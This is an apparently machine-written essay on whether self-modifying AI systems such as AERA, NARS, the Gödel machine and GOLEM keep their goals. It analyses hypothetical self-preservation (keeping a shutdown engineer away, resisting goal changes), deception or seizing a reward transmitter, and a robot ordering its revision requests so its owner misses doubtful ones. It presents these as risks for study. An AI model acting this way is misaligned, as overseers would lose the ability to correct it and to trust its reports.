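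People would still have to make sure that the specification was right. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the person also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. Similarly, a robot that never moves satisfies a rule against entering dark rooms.

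A specification can't always be worked out from the facts. In PROSE, some rules about which parts could be combined followed from the physical structure of the equipment. Others existed only because the marketing department wanted them or because they made manufacturing cheaper. Analyzing the equipment would not have revealed those, so the developers had to get them from people at the company.

Readability is probably most valuable in the specification, which may be only a few pages long even if the system has millions of rules. Experts could read all of it carefully and argue about what it leaves out. PROSE's developers went through its rules with product experts, who often corrected misunderstandings.

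But that requires a specification that states what people want in terms a checker can use. Such a specification is fairly easy to write for the number of circuit boards on a shelf and much harder for a goal such as S1's "pleasing the interviewer".

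## Keeping goals fixed while the rest is rewritten

Even a well-written goal does little good if the system later replaces it. A self-programming system changes the rules it uses to plan, learn and interpret its inputs, so designers need some reason to expect its goals to stay the same. They have tried forbidding the system to change its goals, making it prove that each rewrite serves them, and relying on the system's own reasons for keeping them. Others prefer to teach the system and test it as it develops. Methods that preserve a goal also preserve a mistaken one, and some make the mistake harder to correct.

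### What AERA's protection covers

Nivel and colleagues write that an autonomous system must never rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the management of its motivations, because a system that could change this might cross the limits its designers had set. In AERA, this part includes the drives and the hand-written models that define success for them. A reviewer could check this safeguard by reading the executive to confirm that no learned model can edit a drive.

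An intact drive can still lose out to another goal. Some drives are constraints, such as "stay out of dark rooms". If pursuing one goal would make another fail, AERA compares their expected values (urgency × likelihood). It calculates urgency as follows:

urgency = 1 − time left / (longest time left for any input + U)

Here U is a setting greater than zero. Suppose the delivery robot runs on AERA with U set to two hours. Its constraint about dark rooms covers the next eight hours, and it has to deliver a parcel to a dark room within one hour. The constraint has an urgency of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and the delivery 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Programmers set the likelihood of a drive, so suppose they chose 1 for the constraint, while the robot's models give the delivery 0.5. Multiplying urgency by likelihood gives expected values of 0.2 for the constraint and 0.45 for the delivery. AERA cancels the delivery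 only if the constraint it threatens has the higher expected value, so the robot enters the dark room.

The designers could fix this by reissuing the constraint every six minutes. If nothing else had a later deadline than the parcel, the constraint's expected value would rise to about 0.97 and the delivery's would fall to about 0.33. But a reviewer who checked only that the drive was unchanged would have missed the problem.

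Nivel and colleagues want some of this flexibility, and require a system to be able to postpone or drop even its primary objectives when resources are scarce. That makes sense for a controller that can't save everything in an emergency, but it means a protected drive isn't necessarily an absolute limit.

Learned models can also change what counts as meeting a drive while its wording stays the same. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a system can modify its evaluation criterion and its representation of itself. It would need both to judge whether a change had left it the same system. AERA's self-modification is far more limited, but Hyperon's design could allow the extreme case unless the developers protected the criterion and the self-representation.

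Protection therefore has to cover the rules for settling conflicts and the observations that count as success, as well as the text of the goal. Each added protection makes the system more predictable but might prevent a change it needs.

### Correcting a system that only takes instructions

Nivel and colleagues define autonomy as being "free from interference from the outside", and they count the system's designers as outsiders. An operator can therefore only give an AERA system instructions, which the system evaluates itself, "like a human would".

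This is a problem if a drive turns out to be wrong. Suppose a system has learned to flatter people because its drive is to be thanked, and its owner tells it to stop. The instruction is just another input, and the system will act on it only if some model links obeying to one of its drives. If obeying brings thanks, the system will obey, but it may return to flattery if that brings more. It has no basis for concluding that the drive is wrong, because nothing in its motivation ranks above its drives.

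Nivel and colleagues give "keep operating successfully" as one example of a drive. A system with this drive might learn that visits from a certain engineer usually end in a shutdown. Its planner would then predict that a visit would make the drive fail, and would favour sub-goals that kept the engineer away. Muehlhauser put the general argument for expecting such resistance to Thórisson, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) restates it, listing protection of the goal itself among the likely sub-goals. A few ordinary causal models would be enough to produce this behaviour in AERA, even if it didn't understand the argument.

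The ban on rewriting drives doesn't apply to AERA's engineers. S1 ran on a desktop computer, so its developers could presumably stop it, edit a drive and start it again. It would be sensible for overseers to keep that access in any later system and to avoid drives that reward staying switched on. Stopping a system to edit a drive would be harder if it ran some of the machinery that AERA's designers hope to control, such as power grids, because the shutdown itself could be dangerous.

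### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, takes almost the opposite approach to protected drives. His machine can rewrite any part of its software, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Its starting software contains:

- a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite poor at first
- axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, the costs of computation, what is known about the environment, and the machine's utility function
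- a proof searcher, which runs programs that generate proofs from those axioms.

The utility function states what the machine is trying to maximise. A typical one is the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at the current step t, T is the machine's last step, and E is the expected value given the current state of the machine and its environment.

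The searcher produces pairs, each containing a rewriting program called switchprog and a proof. The machine runs switchprog once it has proved the target theorem, which states that running switchprog now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is.

"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left, earns 2 points per step and has time for only one rewrite. It finds one that takes 100 steps to install. The machine would earn nothing during installation and 3 points per step afterwards. Installing it would yield 900 × 3 = 2,700 points, compared with 2,000 for never changing. But suppose another 100 steps of searching would reveal a rewrite that takes just as long to install and earns 4 points per step. Waiting for it would yield 200 + 800 × 4 = 3,400 points, so the target theorem is false for the first rewrite,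 and the machine should keep searching.

The goal stays the same because the machine uses its current utility function to evaluate every rewrite, including any that would change the description of that function. In theory, this is a stronger safeguard than keeping the goal in a protected file, because the evaluation covers all of the rewrite's effects.

However, the proof covers only the utility function as written. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are "11". Suppose a person sends this signal after seeing good work. The machine might be able to prove that it would get more reward by deceiving the person or seizing the transmitter. The proof could be correct, and the machine would still rewrite itself to do something its designers never wanted.

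The machine also has to pass up any change it can't prove is an improvement, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, since humans couldn't do much in those cases either. For an overseer, this is a fairly good way to fail, because the machine stays as it is.

Nivel and colleagues raised more practical objections. Nobody had explained how to write a starting problem solver and utility function general enough for difficult tasks. Finding useful rewrites would take either axioms of "tremendous foresight" or a search that would probably need far too much computation. A proof would also have to show that all later rewrites would remain beneficial according to the original utility function.

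Language models have since weakened the objection about search. But designers would still need axioms that accurately describe a hospital or a busy street, and a proof from false axioms guarantees nothing about either. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that practical self-improving systems have replaced Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example.

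### The Löbian obstacle

Relying on proof creates a further difficulty when a system has to approve a successor that will find proofs of its own. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which can approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most direct way to formalise this leads to the "Löbian obstacle", named after the logician Martin Löb.

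Suppose a robot acts only when a logical system T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor with a better planner that follows the same rule and also uses T. The robot might reason as follows:

1. It can't check all the successor's actions in advance, because it would have to do all of the successor's thinking itself.
2. It does know that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe.
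3. If everything T proves is true, those actions will be safe.
4. The robot therefore has to establish that everything T proves is true.
5. It reasons in T, so T would have to prove this about itself, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

To see why the last step fails, take the false statement 0 = 1. T can prove that 0 is not equal to 1. Suppose it could also prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It could then prove that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this to every statement S, showing that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only if it can already prove S.

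The robot would have to reject a good successor because the successor was as strong as the robot. It could approve one that used a weaker system, if T could prove that system reliable. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on. Bas Steunebrink, one of AERA's developers, describes this in Kumar (2016), *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, as a progressive loss of trust in future selves or offspring. The Gödel machine has the same problem whenever the benefit of a rewrite depends on trusting proofs that the new version will find later.

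The successor may still be safe despite this obstacle. A person reasoning outside T can accept that T is reliable and approve the successor on that basis. This is one reason to keep people involved in major rewrites, though their confidence in T would also be an assumption.

Another partial answer is to begin with a long series of logical systems, each able to prove the next one reliable. The robot could then approve one generation for each system in the series. This might be enough for a machine with a limited working life, but its designers would have to choose the number of generations in advance.

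### Replacing proof with probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them over time.

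Their agents use updateless decision theory, which means they take the action they would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation they were in. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, meaning what it will do in every possible situation. Suppose a robot can follow one of two policies. It can rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will turn left tomorrow, or it can only pretend to rewire itself and turn left anyway. Demski and colleagues assume a "fair" world, in which a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour, so the two policies are equally good. The same argument applies to any other self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent.

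Realistic agents can't plan for everything at once, and an agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate its own choices. In another of their examples, an agent chooses between a green and a red button twice, and has forgotten its first choice by the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability q that its other choice is green, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q). It will choose red if q is below one third, even though it would earn more by choosing green twice. An agent with this problem has a reason to rewrite how it makes decisions.

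Demski and colleagues can rule this out by assuming that such problems never arise, but they call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable". They then try more limited assumptions and describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

The fairness assumption is a particular problem for readable systems. If an overseer reads a system's goals and switches it off when they look dangerous, what happens to the system depends on its contents as well as its outward behaviour, so the world is no longer fair in the required sense. A system that expected this might have a reason to change its goals, or at least how they appear to the overseer. The theorem can't be used to predict which it would do.

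### Agents that choose to keep their goals

Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) asked which kinds of agents would keep their goals if they could change them. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), their answer was that self-modification is harmless exactly when the agent evaluates possible futures by its current utility function.

Suppose the delivery robot can replace its goal of delivering parcels with the goal of standing still. If it keeps its goal, it will deliver 20 parcels, worth one point each. If it changes the goal, it will deliver none, but standing still all day will score 100 points under the new goal.

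| How the robot judges the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its current goal | 20 | 0 | Keeps the goal |
| By whichever goal it will have then | 20 | 100 | Changes the goal |
| By its current goal, without realising that a new goal would change its behaviour | 20 | 20 | Either, since it is indifferent |

This result is encouraging because designers would have good reasons to build the first kind of robot anyway. But it assumes that the robot always chooses the best option and correctly predicts what its successor will do. It also assumes that changing the goal has no separate effect on the world. If someone offered to deliver 50 parcels in return for the change, even the first robot would accept.

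Real systems make mistakes, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that the guarantee fails for agents that don't always choose the best action. Such an agent's misalignment may grow exponentially as it modifies itself, because a bad edit may also make its next choice worse. For instance, if the first edit lost the robot 1 per cent of its deliveries and each later edit lost twice as many as the one before, the sixth would lose 32 per cent. Tětek and colleagues found that some other flaws, such as an inaccurate model of the environment, did not cause this kind of growth.

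AERA, NARS and every other practical system have limited knowledge and computing time, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as it stands. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes these formal results as conditional and warns that constraints verified for one version of a system may fail once the system revises how it generates or evaluates changes.

Even where the theorem holds, it implies that an agent will be harder to correct. The first robot compares 20 parcels with none whether the goal would be edited by the robot itself or by its owner, so it has a reason to stop its owner from changing the goal. *The Veto Variable* concludes that such an agent will treat the people who set and enforce its goals as part of an environment to shape.

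An explicit store of goals might help here. In AERA, a plan to keep an engineer away would involve sub-goals that a reviewer could search for. But the reviewer would have to recognise their purpose, and a goal such as "door locked at 9:00" looks innocent by itself.

### GOLEM

Goertzel designed GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture) to combine fixed goals with almost unlimited self-improvement. One program controls the system's actions. A surrounding program searches for replacements, which can be completely different from the current program, estimates how well each would achieve the system's goal, and installs one only if it looks better. The goal and the surrounding program stay the same. Goertzel wanted the system to be steadfast, meaning that it would either keep its original goals or stop acting altogether. He supported the design with an informal argument, not a proof.

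An overseer would much rather the system fail by stopping than by pursuing a new goal. However, the design depends on accurate estimates of what a new program will do. The more radical the improvement, the less the system's past experience will help it predict the situations the new program might bring about.

In his 2021 review of his work, Goertzel names GOLEM as an example of the right architecture for "reflective ethics", which he thinks could go beyond what human minds can achieve. He adds that the system would also need the right experiences as it grew, such as working on broadly beneficial goals instead of serving a few parties. He acknowledges that nobody yet has a theory of general intelligence that could guide AI design as precisely as aerodynamics guides aircraft design. Without one, it is hard to predict how a self-modifying system's goals would evolve.

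Goertzel's plans for Hyperon make this question more pressing. In a talk that he and his colleagues reproduce, he describes intelligence as a self-organising process in which goals can vanish and new ones emerge. He compares this to his own life, in which he often redefines or abandons goals while pursuing them. He intends Hyperon to be open-ended in this way and also to achieve complex goals. A GOLEM-like program could perhaps surround Hyperon and reject versions whose goals had drifted, but it would first have to detect the drift, including in goals that Hyperon never wrote down.

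### Steunebrink's case for testing

Steunebrink thinks formal proof is the wrong way to pursue safety. According to Kumar, Steunebrink cites Löb's theorem and the difficulty of finding provably beneficial rewrites, and adds that proofs depend on idealised descriptions of the world and of the constraints people want to impose.

His alternative is "experience-based AI", in which a system keeps or discards changes to itself based on experience. AERA is an example. According to Steunebrink's slides for a 2017 talk, self-modifications should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible.

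The system also has to learn its values from experience. Steunebrink argues that a system can't respect an ethical limit unless it understands how a chain of events could violate it. For example, a robot that must not injure people needs to know that someone might trip over a parcel left on the stairs. He and his colleagues were developing a kind of curriculum, which would determine what to teach a system, in what order, and how to test whether it had understood. If the system failed a test, its teachers could repeat the lesson or start over. This would happen early, while mistakes would still have minor consequences.

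This approach seems more realistic than requiring a complete proof about the world, but it has a deadline. Steunebrink argues that people can't directly control a system much more powerful than they are, so it will have to control itself. Its values must therefore stabilise before it can stop people, by force or persuasion, from using the off-switch. He wants the system to protect those values against "violation and interference".

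The system therefore has to accept correction until the deadline and resist interference after it. If its teachers have misjudged what it learned, it will protect the wrong values from people who try to correct them. Steunebrink notes in his own slides that the limits people want to impose may not be known in advance and may change over time, which makes it risky to make them permanent.

Readability would be most useful while people could still switch the system off. Reviewers could read the constraints it had learned as well as watch its behaviour, and might notice a loophole that no test had covered. But all the tests would take place during this period, and good behaviour then is weaker evidence of what the system would do once people could no longer switch it off.

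### How far a test can be trusted

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They show that no "gate", an automatic check that always decides whether to accept a proposed rewrite, can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

Their proof constructs a rewrite that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the rewrite itself. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current program outputs 0. If the gate accepts the rewrite, the rewrite outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects the rewrite, the rewrite outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

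Moser and colleagues show that even a gate that makes random choices can't be right at least two thirds of the time on every possible rewrite. They acknowledge that the result is closely related to Rice's theorem, but their example also shows how a system might exploit a check it can predict.

As with Rice's theorem, an overseer can work within this limit by rejecting every doubtful rewrite, though this will also reject some improvements. Designers can also limit how long each test runs and how many rewrites the system proposes. Moser and colleagues prove that exhaustive testing then works, but only for the score measured within those limits.

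Even so, the true score can fall while the measured one rises. Suppose each rewrite gains one point on the tasks in the test and loses two points on other tasks. After ten rewrites, the measured score has risen by 10, but the true score, which covers all the tasks, has fallen by 10. Steunebrink's small, revertible changes would not prevent this, because each one would pass the test and nobody would see a reason to revert it.

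Proof and testing can cover different parts of the same system. A developer might prove that no learned rule can alter the drives, which is a precise claim about code, and test whether the system understands them. Neither the proof nor the tests would establish that the drives were the right ones.

### Goals that accept correction

If no one can be sure of getting the first goals right, designers need goals that allow for later changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn an ordinary goal into a corrigible one, meaning a goal that gives the system no reason to resist proper updates. It treats each action as having two versions, one that blocks the next update and one that accepts it. Under the conditions of its main theorem, the best policy for the new goal is:

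new chance of acting and accepting = old chance of acting and blocking + old chance of acting and accepting

For example, suppose the delivery robot's original goal led it to deliver every parcel but block the update 90 per cent of the time and accept it the other 10 per cent. With the new goal, it would still deliver every parcel but would always accept the update. It would be just as good at its job until the update arrived.

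This answers the worry that a competent system must resist correction. But the theorem covers only goals that place no value on their own survival, and it assumes that the world otherwise treats the system the same under either goal. The people who send the updates also matter more, since the system will accept a bad update as readily as a good one. And a self-programming system would have to keep the new goal through its later rewrites, so designers would have to hold fixed its willingness to accept correction.

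A system might also accept a correction without being able to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that changes that improve a system's performance can damage its ability to learn. If the system alters how it represents the world or updates its knowledge, it may no longer be able to apply a limited amount of feedback to new situations. The delivery robot might learn from one reprimand not to enter a particular dark room, but no longer apply the lesson to other dark rooms.

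*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* points out that overseers would also have to distinguish authorised changes from unauthorised ones. Part of this is easy with explicit drives, because the developers could keep a signed copy of each drive outside the system and compare it with the one in use. The comparison would reveal any change to the text, but not whether the robot had started to give its deliveries priority over staying out of dark rooms.

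## When the goal's wording stays but its meaning changes

Comparing a drive with its signed copy can show only that the wording is the same. For example, the delivery robot might have a drive to stay out of any room where a person is asleep. If it later learns to classify a shape under a blanket as furniture, the drive will still match the signed copy, but the robot will go in and wake people up. What a goal refers to depends on the system's ontology, the set of concepts it uses to describe the world, so a system that revises those concepts can change what its goal refers to without changing the goal's wording.

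Designers can define a goal in terms of particular sensor readings, and that definition stays the same whatever the system learns. But the readings are only a proxy for what the designers want, and the system may find an easier way to produce them. If the designers instead define the goal in terms of things in the world, as the system's own model describes them, the goal may lose its definition when the model changes.

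### Cheap ways to earn a "thank you"

In the interview experiments, AERA's designers had S1 use a "thank you" or a new question as a stand-in for the interviewer being pleased. For the conversation about recycling, Nivel and colleagues also rewarded the interviewee for speaking.

An invented example shows where this could lead. Suppose S1 is the interviewee, each question takes five seconds, and S1 has learned how often three kinds of reply lead to a "thank you" or a new question:

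| Reply | Length | Success rate | Successes in ten minutes | Time spent speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full, correct answer | 20 s | 90% | 22 | 480 s |
| "I don't know" | 2 s | 95% | 81 | 171 s |
| Rambling about plastic | 35 s | 98% | 15 | 525 s |

A system that maximized its number of successes would say it didn't know, and one that maximized how much it spoke would ramble. The good answer doesn't score highest on either measure. The models behind all three rows could be true and easy to read, in which case a reviewer looking for false beliefs would find none.

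S1 did nothing like this. It had watched two people who were trying to answer properly, so it had no examples of evasion to learn from. A system with the curiosity that its designers want to add would try other replies. Those experiments would help it correct its false models, but they might also help it find shortcuts such as evasion.

A milder effect did appear in the first experiment, where S1 learned models that were simpler than the human behaviour it had observed but achieved the same goals. Learning can drop anything not included in the goals, which is efficient only if the goals are complete.

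Even the "thank you" reached S1 through speech-recognition software, which so often reported words nobody had said that the researchers restricted it to a list of 100 words. A recording or a misheard phrase could have met the goal just as well as real gratitude.

### Goals that refer to the world

An agent whose goal depends only on its observations might prefer to falsify them. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) discusses Ring and Orseau's "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter what it observes. Ring and Orseau argued that an agent seeking an observed reward would use the box, because it could then see the maximum reward at every step.

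In Hibbard's alternative, the agent first infers a model of the world from its observations and actions, then calculates utility from that model. He compares this to caring about his dogs when he can't see or hear them. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges their happiness from that belief. Hibbard demonstrated the approach on two simple examples but did not prove that it always prevents self-delusion.

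Designers have to write such a goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard suggests that they supply descriptions, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent later matches to something in the model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. A wrong match would be worse, for instance if the agent matched the photographs to a life-size portrait of the person. With a readable model, an overseer could check which object the agent had chosen.

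Even a goal correctly matched to an agent's model can lose that match when the model changes. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, which may not include atoms, the goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent has to resolve it before it can plan.

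### When four squares become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the rightmost square has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's method builds a mapping φ, which gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The agent then carries its old utilities over:

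new utility of s = Σ φ(o given s) × old utility of o

Here s is a new state, o is an old state, and the sum covers all the old states.

To find φ, a program also builds a mapping in the other direction and tries to choose the two mappings so that each model can stand in for the other. If the agent translates a state into the old model, simulates an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The program adds up the mismatches and adjusts both mappings to reduce the total.

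The table shows de Blanc's best result, rounded. The last column applies the same mapping to a different goal, which is to stand on the old third square.

| New square | Corresponding old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

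For de Blanc's goal, the agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. For the other goal, the method's result is arbitrary. In the old corridor, the third square was two steps from the left end and one from the right. In the new corridor, those are different squares, and the mapping favors the one next to the right end. Neither model includes the designers' reason for choosing the third square. If they chose it because there was a charging socket two steps from the left end, the agent would now stand in the wrong place.

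De Blanc requires the mapping to ignore the labels on the states. This protects it from misleading labels, but also discards any clue the labels might give about what the designers meant. The result also depends on the search. The program started from random values and settled on several different solutions. De Blanc kept the best of ten runs.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large ontologies. A model with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, so a mapping between two such models would have about a trillion entries.

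For a small model, though, a reviewer can read the mapping and reject it before the agent acts on it. De Blanc suggests that before switching the agent on, the programmers translate its goal into every ontology they anticipate. A self-programming system is supposed to invent concepts that its programmers didn't anticipate, so some translations would have to wait until it was running.

### How concepts drift in NARS

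The ontological crisis De Blanc describes happens at a definite moment, when one complete model replaces another, but in NARS there is no such moment because concepts change gradually. NARS also doesn't use a utility function over complete states. In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer argue that decision theory and reinforcement learning make assumptions about knowledge and resources that a generally intelligent system can't meet.

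*Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) defines the meaning of a term as its experienced relations with other terms. In the simplest version, these relations link the term to its known kinds and to the categories it is known to belong to. The word "bird" means nothing to NARS until it appears in the system's experience, for example in the statement that birds are animals. Each further statement about birds changes the word's meaning a little.

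Suppose a robot running NARS has the goal of performing helpful acts. It believes that helpful acts earn thanks, and it learns that compliments earn thanks too. NARS has a rule, abduction, that treats a shared property as evidence that one thing is a kind of the other. If both beliefs have a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the robot concludes that compliments are helpful acts, with a frequency of 1 and this confidence:

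(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 1) = 0.45

That is weak support. But if ten shared properties, each learned from separate inputs, lead to the same conclusion, the revision rule raises the confidence to 8.1/9.1 = 0.89. The robot then counts compliments as helpful acts almost as firmly as if its owner had told it they were, although the wording of its goal hasn't changed.

A reviewer could discover this change in meaning by listing everything the robot counts as a helpful act. However, NARS uses only part of a term's meaning at a time, depending on its current tasks and priorities, so the reviewer couldn't tell from the list which of those acts the robot will consider in its next decision.

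Wang accepts that "bird" may never mean the same to NARS as to a person, but argues that no two people have identical concepts either, and that they understand each other because they share a world. As a system communicates with others, its use of a word should move closer to theirs. This is a good answer for words that often come up in conversation, but a weaker one for concepts the system uses only in its own reasoning.

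Some NARS goals are ambiguous even if no concept changes. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) describes a system that can press a button. Pressing it while a light is on leads to hurt 70 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of all presses are followed by no hurt. NARS programmers have often expressed "avoid hurt" as the goal "not hurt". The system can treat "not hurt" as an event to bring about, and it presses the button because pressing usually comes before that event. It may press even when the light is on, because 90 per cent is greater than 70 per cent.

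A person who read the goal "not hurt" would probably approve it. Xu adds a separate "anti-goal" for events the system should avoid, and a rule that an action counts as preventing an event only if the outcome would be different without it. A minimal system with these additions acted or held back correctly in four small tests.

### Derived goals that outlive their purpose

When NARS can't achieve a goal directly, it uses its beliefs to derive other goals that should help. In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that the system doesn't permanently record which goal led to which, partly because it lacks the resources. It handles each derived goal independently, which can lead to what Wang calls "goal alienation", where a goal that began as a means becomes an end and may even prevent the system from achieving the original goal.

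NARS has some protection against acting rashly. A newly derived goal adjusts the system's desire for an event, and NARS pursues the event only if that desire is strong enough. If two goals conflict, NARS pursues the one it desires more strongly. But a derived goal can gain support from several sources.

Suppose a robot's owner gives it the goals of delivering parcels, answering calls and patrolling the corridors, each with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. The robot's belief that a full battery leads to success at each goal has the same frequency and confidence. Each goal therefore supports having a full battery with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which corresponds to about 4.3 units of evidence. Together the three goals provide 12.8 units, which gives a confidence of 12.8/13.8 = 0.93. The goal of having a full battery now has a higher confidence than any of the three goals it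 serves, so the robot might stay at the charger when a delivery is due.

Complaints about late parcels could weaken the robot's desire for a full battery, if the robot connected them with charging. But if the owner withdrew two of the three goals, the desire could remain as strong as before. A reviewer would be able to read the goal but might find no record of why the robot had it.

Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021) accept in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* that a system with a very long life may replace all its original goals with new ones. Wang considers this unavoidable. Designers could allow only derived goals that the system can prove consistent with the originals, but he thinks the result would be a conventional computer with no intelligence. He adds that people enjoy art and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served.

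### Wang's case for education

If a system's original goals don't determine its later ones, Wang thinks designers should pay more attention to its experience. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), he and Muehlhauser debated whether designers could make such a system safe. Wang argued that a friendly AI would result mainly from "proper education, not proper design", and compared designers to parents, who can't be required to have a baby who will never become a criminal.

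A later chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes how this would work. The core of NARS stays fixed, and designers can load some goals and beliefs into its memory. Teachers then control what the system experiences until it is mature enough to release. They can also copy an educated system's memory into a new one. This would help an overseer because one careful audit could cover many copies at release, though each copy would learn different things afterward.

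Wang admits that nobody can fully control a complex system's experience, and that a system with good goals can still do harm through ignorance. He also expects many systems to develop goals such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems*, Wang (2012) argues that people have such goals too, and that the solution is to keep these goals from becoming dominant. The battery example suggests that this would take constant attention, because no single step in it looks dangerous.

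Muehlhauser replied that an advanced system would have a reason to preserve its final goals. That argument assumes the system treats some goals as final, but Wang's NARS lets all its goals compete. Either view is a problem for an overseer, because the system will defend a mistaken goal if Muehlhauser is right and may not keep a good one if Wang is right.

### Where a network keeps its goal

A gradient-trained network has no written goal that a reviewer could compare with its current behavior. Developers can give a language model instructions in plain English, but the weights determine how the model interprets them, and further training can change that interpretation.

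Language models have a problem similar to the one in NARS. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) explain that these models rest on a view in which a word's meaning depends on its relations to other words in the model. A standard objection to this view is that any change could alter meanings throughout the system. Observation doesn't settle the concepts either, because different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, as *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out.

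Neural networks may have an advantage here. If shared experience makes meanings more alike, as Wang argues, a model trained on a vast amount of human writing may understand "helpful" in a more human way than a robot that has learned the word from a few hundred encounters. But if the model's understanding changed, a reviewer would have to infer this from its behaviour or activations, whereas in NARS the reviewer could read a statement that compliments are helpful acts.

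### Putting a revision to a person

An explicit ontology can also record where a goal came from, who authorised it and what counts as completing it. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026) says that such records let a system detect conflicts and unauthorised changes, but don't determine which values the system should adopt. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) makes a similar point with the example of an agent that can't check into a hotel because it is at home. The ontology helped a language model set out the contradiction in a form people could inspect, but didn't resolve it by itself.

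A system could use these records to ask for help. Suppose the delivery robot is about to broaden its concept of a voice. It could apply the old and new definitions to its last 1,000 recorded sounds and show its owner only those that the two definitions classify differently. If there were 12, all from radios, the owner could reject the change in a few minutes without reading any rules. The method would miss kinds of sound that the robot had never recorded. It would also have to ignore most small changes, or a system like NARS would ask constantly.

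The owner can judge the change only if the system's concepts still capture the distinctions that matter to the owner. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines a translation between ontologies. In the linear case, each feature of one ontology must equal a fixed weighted sum of the other's features. If the robot has already merged voices and radios into one concept and kept nothing else that separates them, no such translation can recover "a person is calling".

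Asking people also gives the system a reason to influence their answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that an agent that correctly treats humans as the source of value might still try to make human values easier to satisfy. A robot that wanted its revisions approved might learn that its owner checks the first few carefully and accepts the rest, and then put the doubtful ones last. The log would show the order, but the owner would look for a pattern in it only if they already suspected something.

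## Whether readable systems can match networks, and designs that combine the two

Having people approve changes to a system's concepts improves safety only if the system works well enough for someone to use it. If a neural network does the same job far better, companies will choose the network instead.

As of late 2026, networks are far ahead on most tasks. AERA's S1 learned to hold a simple interview about recycling, while language models can discuss almost any subject and write working software. NARS's demonstrations are smaller than S1's. The Darwin Gödel Machine does much harder work, but a gradient-trained network writes its code. These comparisons are rough because the developers set their systems different tasks. A few recent experiments compare explicit learners with networks on the same tasks.

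### AXIOM after 10,000 steps

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a program that learns simple video games from the pixels on the screen, without a neural network or gradient descent. It builds four collections of statistical patterns:

- The first groups pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a shape.
- The second sorts the objects into types.
- The third is a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing, each described by a linear equation.
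- The fourth links situations to motions and rewards, for example what happens when a ball meets a paddle.

The collections grow during play. For each new observation y, AXIOM calculates how well every existing pattern explains it and gives the best one a score. It adds a new pattern if that score is below

log p₀(y) + log α

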